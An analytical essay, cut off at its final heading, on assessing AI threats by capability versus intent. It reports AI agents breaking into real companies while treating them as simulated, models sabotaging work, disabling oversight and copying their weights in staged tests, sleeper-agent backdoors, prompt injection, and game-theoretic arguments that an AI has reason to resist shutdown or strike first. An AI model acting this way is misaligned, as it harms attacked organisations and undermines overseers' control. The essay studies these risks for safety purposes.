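Anthropic's researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, which no intelligence agency can do with a foreign government. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that it had no permission, it went ahead much less often.

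In the original run, a third model, used only for internal research, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. That made it look like the most careful of the three, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate. Its conclusions also leave out a separate incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after British government testers had deliberately given it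 access.

A reckless person can be dangerous without intending harm, like a driver who speeds past a school. Neither investigation found that the models were hostile to the organisations they broke into. An assessor who considered only whether the models meant harm, and decided they did not, would have rated the threat as zero despite the models' considerable hacking ability. Propensity, meaning how often a model does the harmful thing for whatever reason, is more useful here.

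Anthropic tried to measure what stands in for intention in an AI system by recreating the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% might overstate what they would do on a real network. But the figure might also be about right, since Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems.

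### What a passed test is worth

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious in Mythos 5. How reassuring a passed test is depends mainly on how often a harmful model would also pass it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden harmful disposition. They have a test that harmless models pass 95% of the time and harmful ones pass 80% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 900 would be harmless and 100 harmful. The test would pass 855 harmless models and 80 harmful ones, so a model that passes has an 80 in 935 chance of being harmful, or about 8.6%. It would fail 45 harmless models and 20 harmful ones, so a model that fails has a 20 in 65 chance of being harmful, or about 31%.

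A failure on this test is worth investigating, but a pass barely changes the developers' estimate of how likely the model is to be harmful. If harmful models passed only 5% of the time, a pass would be much stronger evidence that a model is not harmful.

| How often harmful models pass | Chance of harm after a pass | Chance of harm after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
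| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

How likely harm must be before precautions are worthwhile depends on their cost and on how much harm they would prevent. With the 2.5% threshold from the earlier arming example, passing the 80% test would not change the decision, but passing the 5% test would.

Evaluation awareness moves a test towards the top row, because a harmful model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards honesty. If harmful models passed an honesty test 91% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of harm only from 10% to 9.6%.

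More tests help only if they can catch different things. If ten of the 80% tests gave independent results, ten passes would lower the chance of harm to about 2%. But a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other nine. If the later results just repeated the first, ten passes would leave the chance at 8.6%.

Developers rarely know how often harmful models would pass a test, since they cannot collect a hundred models with hidden dispositions and try the test on them. They can train models to have a known flaw and count how many the test catches, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three models. But those researchers used relatively little training data and suspect it taught only surface habits. A test that catches such models could still miss a disposition that formed over a long training run.

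## Where AI systems differ from rival states

If behavioural tests are this hard to interpret, assessors could look only at what an AI system can do and ignore what it is inclined to do. Some writers on AI recommend this, borrowing the reasoning from military intelligence.

### The argument for carrying the reasoning over

*The Intent Problem in AI Threat Assessment* (2026), a short research note, argues that an AI system's intent is impossible to map because its behaviour is partly random, varies with context and may be deceptive. According to the note, intelligence analysts who cannot read a rival's intent should rely on its capabilities, so bodies that oversee AI should "anchor threat assessment entirely on capability signals". Supporters add that monitoring AI capabilities is inexpensive and useful even if the danger turns out to be small, whereas failing to monitor them could be catastrophic.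 That is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for withholding a useful model, which has much greater downsides.

In a May 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists applies a formula like Singer's to AI, keeping both capability and intent, but warns that such formulas are only rough guides. According to the report, greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent, but it does let a system pursue its objectives more effectively. AI also makes human intent harder to judge. If a general delegates decisions to a system, outsiders have to infer what the general wants from outputs that the general may only partly understand. The Federation therefore advises analysts to study the institutions that use AI and the pressures on them, rather than the technology in isolation.

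Leaving intent out of the formula means assuming that every system is equally likely to do harm. Two equally capable models would get the same rating even if one cheated on 1% of its tasks and the other on 60%, a spread about as wide as the one Gray Swan measured.

The note gives three reasons for leaving it out: randomness, context and deception. Randomness is the weakest reason, because testers can estimate the odds of a behaviour by running many trials, as they could with a die. Context is a bigger obstacle, because testers can measure behaviour in the settings they care about most but can't try every setting. Deception is the best reason. The note cites Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.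 But the researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, not that ordinary training produces it.

### What a developer can do that a government cannot

The case for planning against a rival state's capabilities began with the premise that outsiders cannot see what the state intends. An AI developer is more like an insider, because it chooses the training data and decides which behaviour to reward. American officials had no comparable influence over Khrushchev. If developers could reliably train a model to be harmless, its capabilities would matter much less.

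Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system the intentions they want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that developers reward a system for what it does but mostly do not know why it does it. A program rewarded for reaching a coin, for example, learned to run right instead. Training still makes most models far more helpful and less harmful, which weakens the case for looking only at capability, but developers cannot rely on training alone.

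Developers can also inspect a model, copy it and test the copies repeatedly in the same situation. Suppose a model never takes the harmful action in 3,000 trials of a tempting situation. If its true rate of harmful action in that situation were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. Governments cannot get a comparable figure for a rival state from archives or spies.

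However, the same test would miss a rate of 1 in 10,000 about three times in four. If a widely used agent with that rate met the situation a million times, it would take the harmful action about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that recognises tests may not. Even so, of all the differences between AI systems and rival states, repeated testing most weakens the claim that an AI system's dispositions are unknowable.

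### Law and the choice to build

States have to protect themselves because no higher authority will do it for them. AI developers and their customers, by contrast, are subject to governments. A court can fine a company, a regulator can demand its records, and the police can arrest someone who uses a model to rob a bank. A hospital or a bank therefore does not have to prepare alone for everything an AI system could do.

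Law has limits here, though. It deters people who have money or freedom to lose, and an AI agent has neither. It often takes effect after the damage is done, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic. Rendall and colleagues also note that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is hard when they are not all under one sovereign state.

A legal order also makes it easier to impose one capability-based precaution, mandatory testing. A government can require all drivers to pass a test without accusing any of them of planning to hurt someone, but nobody could require the Soviet Union to pass a test before it built missiles.

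American officials could not control whether the Soviet Union had those missiles. An AI developer that fears what its next model could do can decline to train it, or train it and keep it off the market. In the earlier arming example, this would be a third option that removes any chance of attack, though it would also give up whatever good the model would have done. This strengthens the case for acting on capability, because the developer can limit capability before there is any behaviour to test.

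The usual reply is that somebody else will build the model anyway. When many developers could each build something dangerous, the least cautious one determines the outcome. Rendall and colleagues call this version of the problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten developers consider a model that is too dangerous to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real developers read one another's research and would make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but there are also more than ten developers. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

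The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the United States and China are racing to build such a system. China does not obviously talk or act as though it is racing, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. An American official who wants to build a dangerous system because China *could* build one is planning against capabilities in the Cold War sense. But the American system would itself be a second capability for the United States to worry about.

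### Abilities that are hard to count

Mearsheimer's contrast between countable weapons and hidden intentions fits AI poorly because AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they regard current assessments of its abilities as imprecise and often wrong. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that AI systems are harder than military equipment to observe and verify from outside. It adds that governments and companies may exaggerate a system's performance to deter rivals or attract investors, or conceal it to keep an advantage.

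Even a model's developer may not know everything it can do because, unlike a missile's range, a model's performance can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the score of an OpenAI model that customers were already using rose from about 18% to 79%, with no change to the model itself.

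This weakens the case for relying on capability, since much of its appeal was that it is easier to measure than intentions. The best response is to assume that a model can do somewhat more than it did in tests, although nobody knows how much more.

How much a model adds to a threat also depends on who uses it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes the path to a serious attack as a ladder on which every attacker already has some of the rungs, and AI supplies a few more. A state weapons programme may need only one of them, while a novice with the same help may still be far from able to carry out the attack.

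*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests of hacking ability, arguing that assessors also need to know which attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. In its case study, models complied with most requests for help but were only moderately accurate, and the paper rated the risk as moderate. Models have improved enormously since then, so that rating is out of date. The point about adoption still holds, and it means assessors again have to consider the intentions of human attackers, which police and intelligence agencies have long experience of judging.

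### Changeable behaviour and short records

A few days of retraining can change a model's behaviour, much as one election can change a state's intentions, but someone other than the model's developer may do the retraining. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The altered model keeps much of its ability, but tests of the original's behaviour are little help in predicting what it will do. This is a strong argument for basing plans on a model's capabilities when its weights have been published or stolen.

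The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. In the arming example, a country that could rearm in less than about ten months could safely wait and see. A developer can withdraw such a model within hours of noticing a problem. But an agent may do a lot of damage in those hours, and noticing can take much longer. Anthropic found the fourth of its 2026 break-ins only after publishing an account of the other three. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI far more intelligent than people might also copy itself to other computers before anyone could turn it off.

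New AI models have almost no track record. Even a long record can still mislead, as it did in 1962, when American officials had been watching the Soviet government for more than 40 years and misjudged what it would do in Cuba. A short record makes it even harder to estimate how a model will behave, so its capabilities carry more weight in a threat assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, suggests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that watching earlier models in everyday use can help assess new ones. This works best when a new model resembles the old one. Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic recreated the older model's break-in, but nobody could have predicted the size of the improvement from the older model's record.

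A popular model also builds up a record quickly. At a million tasks a day, it does 30 million in a month, more than enough to reveal its everyday habits. But very few of those tasks will have given it a chance to do something catastrophic, so the record is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

| Difference from a rival state | Effect on the case for planning against capability | Best reply |
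|---|---|---|
| Developers shape an AI's dispositions | Weakens it, because training can make harm less likely | Developers cannot tell which goal produced the behaviour they rewarded |
| Developers can inspect, copy and retest a model | Weakens it more than any other difference | A model may recognise tests, and no test covers every setting |
| AI developers and users live under the law | Weakens it within a country | Law deters people rather than models, and often acts too late |
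| The party assessing the capability can decline to create it | Strengthens it | Another developer may create it |
| Nobody can count an AI's abilities as they count missiles | Weakens it, because capability is no longer the easy factor to measure | Assume the model can do more than it did in tests |
| Retraining can change behaviour quickly | Strengthens it, especially for published or stolen weights | A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers |
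| New models have short records | Strengthens it | Earlier models and heavy use provide some evidence |

### The trusted insider

An AI agent working inside a company is more like an employee than a rival state. The company chose it, gave it passwords and can watch what it does. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the American government's concept of insider risk to such agents. Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access to systems or information will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The concept covers careless clerks as well as spies, so a company can use it without deciding whether an AI agent has intentions.

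Employers both judge people's characters and limit what they can do. A bank, for example, checks its cashiers' references and locks the vault. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that AI developers need both kinds of protection against their own staff because even the best vetting cannot eliminate the risk. Foreign agents are particularly difficult to catch. It recommends tracking every security violation, whether or not anyone meant harm.

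*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that a misaligned agent can be dangerous in the same way as the most dangerous human insiders, who sincerely believe in a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals. These insiders seem loyal and pass security audits, and the problem appears only in circumstances the audits did not cover. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this follows only because it defines the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. It does not show that all misaligned models would pass, and Højmark and colleagues' method usually identified whom their specially trained models were trying to please. The survey's advice to keep monitoring agents after release is sensible whether or not tests can detect misalignment.

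The comparison with rival states fails when a company runs many copies of one model. Banks often require two employees to open a vault. If each has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. If the second employee is a copy of the first, the chance may be close to 1 in 100, because whatever is wrong with one is probably wrong with the other. A company that wants to check an agent's work should therefore use a different model or a person.

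Outsiders can also turn an AI agent against its employer more easily than they can turn an employee. A foreign intelligence service may spend months recruiting a clerk. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) explains that AI agents receive instructions and data in the same everyday language and have trouble telling them apart. An attacker can hide a command in an email that the agent has to read, and the agent may carry it out using its employer's passwords. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Limiting what the agent can access would help, whereas vetting it for bad intentions would not, because it has none of its own. Setting such limits is a form of planning against capability that does not treat the agent as an enemy.

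### The attacker without a state

People who might misuse AI resemble terrorist groups more than states, and the same may be true of AI systems that escape their developers' control. Vandepeer argues that judging threats by capability and intention suited the Cold War, when everyone knew who the rivals were, but is too simple for terrorist groups. He examined the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings. American, Australian and British agencies had relied mainly on capability and intention, and each attack surprised them.

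The attackers' capabilities were as hard to see as their intentions. The hijackers of 11 September learned to fly at American flight schools and seized American airliners, so a search for al-Qaeda's weapons would not have found them. The London bombers made explosives from ordinary products they could buy without arousing suspicion. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA learned to make bombs and mortars just before using them, so its stockpile was a poor guide to what it could do. Intentions could also change at the last moment. On 21 July 2005, one of five men carrying bombs in London apparently changed his mind and left his bomb in a bin.

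Vandepeer rejects the idea that analysts who cannot measure intent should rely on capability, or the reverse. This is the most direct objection to the argument that AI's intent is too ambiguous to assess, so assessors should rely on capability instead. Relying on capability helps only if it is easier to measure than intent, and for AI it may not be.

He also objects that the two-factor approach assumes analysts know whose capability and intention they are assessing. Agencies knew where the Soviet Union was, but they often could not tell who belonged to a terrorist group, or whether a group existed at all. With AI, the actor might be a model, one copy of it, a person giving it orders, or a group of agents working together. About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face together, and assessing them one at a time would not have revealed what they could do as a group.

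After 2001 some analysts tried starting with where people or infrastructure were exposed, without first identifying an attacker. An Australian Senate committee later concluded that intelligence agencies should have assessed Bali specifically, because so many Australians and other Westerners gathered in its hotels and nightclubs. A hospital can likewise fix flaws in its software without knowing whether the next intruder will be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent. But terrorists have an almost unlimited choice of targets, so a list of everything they might attack is as unmanageable as the list of enemy capabilities that Abbot Smith tried to shorten in 1956. To shorten the list of targets, analysts again have to judge what attackers want.

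Vandepeer studied only attacks that succeeded, which may make the usual method look worse than it is. He also mentions a success for the security agencies, when British police arrested two groups in 2004 on suspicion of planning an attack with a radioactive bomb. He concludes that the agencies must already have had direct access to the groups. Agencies rarely have such access to terrorist groups, but developers have direct access to every model they train, at least until somebody else obtains the weights.

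AI attacks are also easier to repeat than terrorist attacks, which makes AI more dangerous. Vandepeer doubts the common assumption that a group that has just carried out a major attack is ready to do it again. Suicide attackers die, security tightens and the group may have used up its best people. A model can still be used after it breaks into a computer network, and anyone who has its weights can run a thousand copies against other networks the same afternoon.

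## Whether to presume that capable AI is hostile

People can respond to a capable AI by strengthening safeguards as its capabilities grow, regarding it as an enemy, or deciding not to create the capability. A family has similar options when a locksmith moves in across the street. It could fit a better lock, treat her as a burglar and warn the neighbours about her, or, if it had the power, stop anyone in town from learning to pick locks.

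### What each conclusion needs

A better lock can be worth fitting even if the locksmith is honest, because someone could steal her tools. In the earlier arming example, preparing was worthwhile above a 2.5% chance of attack. If a more capable AI could do ten times as much damage, and a precaution of the same cost still prevented it, the threshold would fall to 0.25%. The case for safeguards therefore grows with capability even if nobody's opinion of the AI changes, though the harm must still be likely enough to justify the cost.

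Regarding an AI as an enemy requires several more premises. The AI must have aims that last from one occasion to the next, those aims must conflict with people's, and it must be willing to harm people to achieve them. Treating it as an enemy must also make people safer, but the security dilemma shows how this can backfire.

The case for not building a capable AI requires that the harm remaining after safeguards outweigh the benefits, and that refusing to build it prevent or usefully delay its arrival. Neither condition requires the AI to be hostile. A perfectly obedient model that helped anyone start a pandemic could be too dangerous to build, so someone can support the proposed US ban on superintelligence without expecting AI to rebel.

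### Bargaining with an AI

Even enemies usually avoid war, because it destroys things that both sides want. In the philosophy paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Goldstein asks whether people and AI systems would avoid it too. He applies Fearon's bargaining model of war between states to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people.

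Suppose people and an AI are competing for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40 from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war.

Overconfidence can make such a division impossible. If people put their chance of winning at 80% and the AI puts its own at 70%, people expect 64 from a war and the AI expects 56. Each side wants at least what it expects from war, which adds up to 120, but there is only 100 to divide. If each side instead puts its own chance at 60%, both are overconfident but they can still agree, because each wants only 48, for a total of 96. With these costs, agreement becomes impossible when the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

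Goldstein thinks this kind of information failure is especially likely between people and AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and biological weapons don't affect software. People who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they are certain to win. The two sides won't necessarily disagree just because the odds are hard to judge, but an AI may analyse evidence differently from a person, and each side has a reason to bluff.

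War can also start when both sides want a bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% next year. It could then expect 72 from a war, so it would leave people at most 28 in a bargain. People can expect 40 if they fight now. The AI can promise never to demand more than half, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. If the coming year matters little compared with the years after it, people do better by attacking now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first.

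If the AI's chance of winning rises only to 60%, people might still get as much as 52 by waiting. With these numbers, waiting is certain to be worse than fighting only if the AI's chance rises above 75%. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in capability.

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Preventive war takes planning against capabilities to an extreme, because the attacker acts on what a rival will be able to do, regardless of what the rival wants now.

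Some bargains would change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and may then be unable to make people keep their side of the bargain. A war between humans and an AI would also be hard to limit. States sometimes hold back because both sides recognise the same limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

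Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and perhaps giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. Better measurement and a cap would also help against accidents and misuse, so they may be worthwhile even if no AI ever wants a war. The case for giving up Antarctica depends entirely on Goldstein's model of conflict, which assumes that AI systems already have conflicting goals and the power to pursue them. The model explains how such a conflict could turn violent, but not how likely AI systems are to develop those goals and gain that power.

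### The prisoner's dilemma and AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*) that current law makes such a conflict more likely. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at will. In their model, people and an AI can each "attack" the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering or destroying people.

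| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people expect the AI to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. If they expect it to be peaceful, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AI can reason the same way. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

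Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If a successful surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest version of the problem to solve, so their matrix is not evidence that people and AI are likely to face that dilemma.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. People could still make the AI work for them, though they would have to treat it better, and they might later repeal the right. With slightly different payoffs, the right would fail from the start. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it from rebelling.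 That would leave them with 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving a peaceful AI alone, but an AI left alone would do best by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which corporations already have. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Fines would also begin to deter the AI, because it would have something to lose.

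Trade does not remove the danger, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. How much trust it needs depends on the value of trade. If a long series of trades is worth 10,000 to each side, each does better by trading if the chance that the other will trade is at least one in six. If the series is worth only 5,001, each must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. The proposal therefore still requires both sides to judge each other's intentions.

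In the model, a trade in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and a surprise attack would again be worth more.

### Stable goals, threats and promises

Both models apply only to an AI with goals stable enough to bargain over, and the evidence for such goals is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite staged tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded as an AI protecting a goal might, by introducing subtle mistakes into their work, trying to disable oversight or copying what they took to be their own weights to another server.

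But the Claude model that broke off its attack on a real target continued the attack in most reruns. A model whose aims vary that much between runs may not keep a bargain, though it may also be incapable of a long war.

It is also unclear who would sign the contract. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and leave open how to tell one AI from another. The owner of an AI's bank account might be a set of weights, a single running copy or a group of agents. If a court fined one copy, the others might have no reason to care.

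Deterrence works only if the AI recognises that the consequences are real. Claude Mythos 5, which described the real systems it attacked as simulated, might have dismissed a threatened fine as part of the simulation. Reassurance has a similar problem. Developers often deceive models to test them, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents, so a model that has learned to suspect tests has good reason to doubt a promise of fair treatment.

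### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious danger of letting an AI own property is that it could buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for AI systems of moderate power, because people can control weaker ones anyway, and a much stronger one could defeat people with little loss to itself and might gain nothing from trade. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack in any case, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. This reply depends on people and the AI being in a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI would otherwise have stayed peaceful, giving it resources could create a new danger.

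They would also give AI systems duties along with the rights, such as not improving their own capabilities without human oversight. A court would have to detect violations by an AI that might hide them better than investigators can find them.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI far more capable than people might likewise pay them to maintain its computers. But if the AI is short of energy, it may do better without people, who also need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would then fail.

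Another worry is that AI rights would be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would probably unite to revoke them if an AI did something frightening. That answer weakens their main argument, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people are likely to revoke in a panic.

They also say that forbidding such AI systems until developers can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible". Their proposal is for a world where nobody has managed to impose such a ban.

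### Precautions without an accusation

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), compares AI models to powerful insiders in a company. He says companies should treat them as insider risks, not "because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Microsoft also wants people to keep firm control over shutdown. Giving an AI the right to sue over its own destruction would make it harder for its owner to delete.

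He wants the controls on a model's access to be outside the model, where it cannot change them. No model should be the only check on its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. An authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down mid-task.

Nadella also tells companies to "assume a model is compromised" from the start. This is an instruction for designing systems, so although it sounds like a presumption of hostility, a company can follow it without believing that any particular model is compromised. Microsoft sells security software and may profit if companies take this advice, but that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

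An emergency shutdown mechanism works only if someone notices the problem in time and the model cannot disable the mechanism. Some researchers therefore also plan for a model that tries to defeat its safeguards.

A month before Nadella's essay, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

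Nadella's controls limit what a model can do, while the code concerns what it is inclined to do. Goldstein argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it could no longer pursue that goal. If Microsoft can train its models to accept shutdown anyway, people will not have to bargain with them over it. If the training fails, the company will need a way to shut them down without their consent.

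### The costs of suspicion and of trust

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability".

An example with invented numbers shows when it is worth limiting an agent's access. Suppose the agent is worth 100 to a company that uses it freely, and 85 if the limits slow it down. Serious harm would cost 10,000 without the limits and 1,000 with them. The table shows the average value of each choice.

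| Chance of serious harm | Use the agent freely | Use it with limits | Do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 84 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 10% | −900 | −15 | 0 |

Limiting the agent is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.17% and 8.5%. The company should trust the agent if the chance is lower and do without the agent if it is higher. The results are the same whether the harm would come from a hostile model, a careless one, or a thief who had taken control of the model.

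Limits could also provoke an AI that had goals of its own. If they raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, they would still be worth 55, compared with zero for free use. They would be worse than free use only if they raised the chance above 8.5%. Treating the AI as an enemy would mean giving up more of its benefits and might provoke it further, so the company would need evidence of hostility to justify it.

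A company's accounts leave out much of the harm that suspicion of AI causes other people. If an AI could have helped produce a vaccine a year sooner, the deaths the vaccine would have prevented in that year are part of the harm of holding the AI back, although nobody may ever connect them to a safety rule. The accounts can also leave out harm that AI agents do to outsiders, such as the businesses that Claude models broke into, and a company that does not pay for such harm will tend to trust its agents too much.

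## Overstated and understated estimates of AI capability

A company has to estimate how much damage an agent could do before deciding how tightly to limit it. Many public estimates come from the companies that build AI, much as the U.S. Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile arsenal. Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating in the same way.

### The charge of threat inflation

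The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of existential risk in 2023, and that he and his peers have since turned to warning about jobs. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On this view, the warnings distract from environmental damage and exploited workers.

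Other critics worry about what frightened governments will do. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis argues that companies and commentators get attention with stories of catastrophe, and that laws based on those stories would slow economic growth and hurt poorer people most. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* makes a similar argument and cites a 2013 article on threat inflation, though it accepts that algorithms can pose real threats.

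Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, fear nearly the opposite result. They argue that AI developers use unproven claims about their systems, and talk of an arms race with China, to hurry unreliable AI into military use. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave elected governments to decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, but governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI.

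Exaggerating AI's capabilities can lead to too much caution or too little. A government that overrates AI as a weapon may restrict it needlessly, and an army that overrates it as an assistant may trust it with decisions it gets wrong.

Lewis supports his case with a list of predicted disasters that never came, including famine and overpopulation. Failed predictions alone don't prove that threats were exaggerated, and one of his examples is poor. He compares a 2019 warning that a pandemic would kill tens of millions with the 7 million deaths from Covid-19, which is roughly the number countries reported. The World Health Organization estimates nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

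AI companies have a commercial motive to overstate what their models can do, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them. The CIA made its own missile forecast worse by rejecting the Army's and Navy's figures because it suspected their motives. AI companies also have a motive to understate danger, since a model that looks safe is easier to sell.

### Why scores come out too high

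A test can overstate a model's ability if some of the answers were in its training data, a problem testers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems in a 100-question test without having seen the answers, but 40 of the solutions were in its training data. It gets those 40 right from memory and half of the other 60, for a score of 70%. On new problems it would score 50%. Anthropic's researchers avoided contamination by having their model look for software flaws that nobody had yet discovered (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

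Practice networks are usually easier to attack than real ones, because no security staff are watching and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. The difference could be large. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each one, even a model that never makes a mistake will finish only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% chance, it will finish about 72% of the time.

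Capability estimates also depend on the scoring rule. Some testers report how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt scores 20% on the single-attempt measure and about 97% on the 16-attempt measure. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can fail privately and try again, and the lower figure to one who gets a single chance.

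Readers can also draw too much from an accurate score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions that people often cite as proof of general reasoning ability. A high score shows that a model can answer such questions. The guide warns that governments already base regulation and funding decisions on such stretched claims.

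### Why scores come out too low

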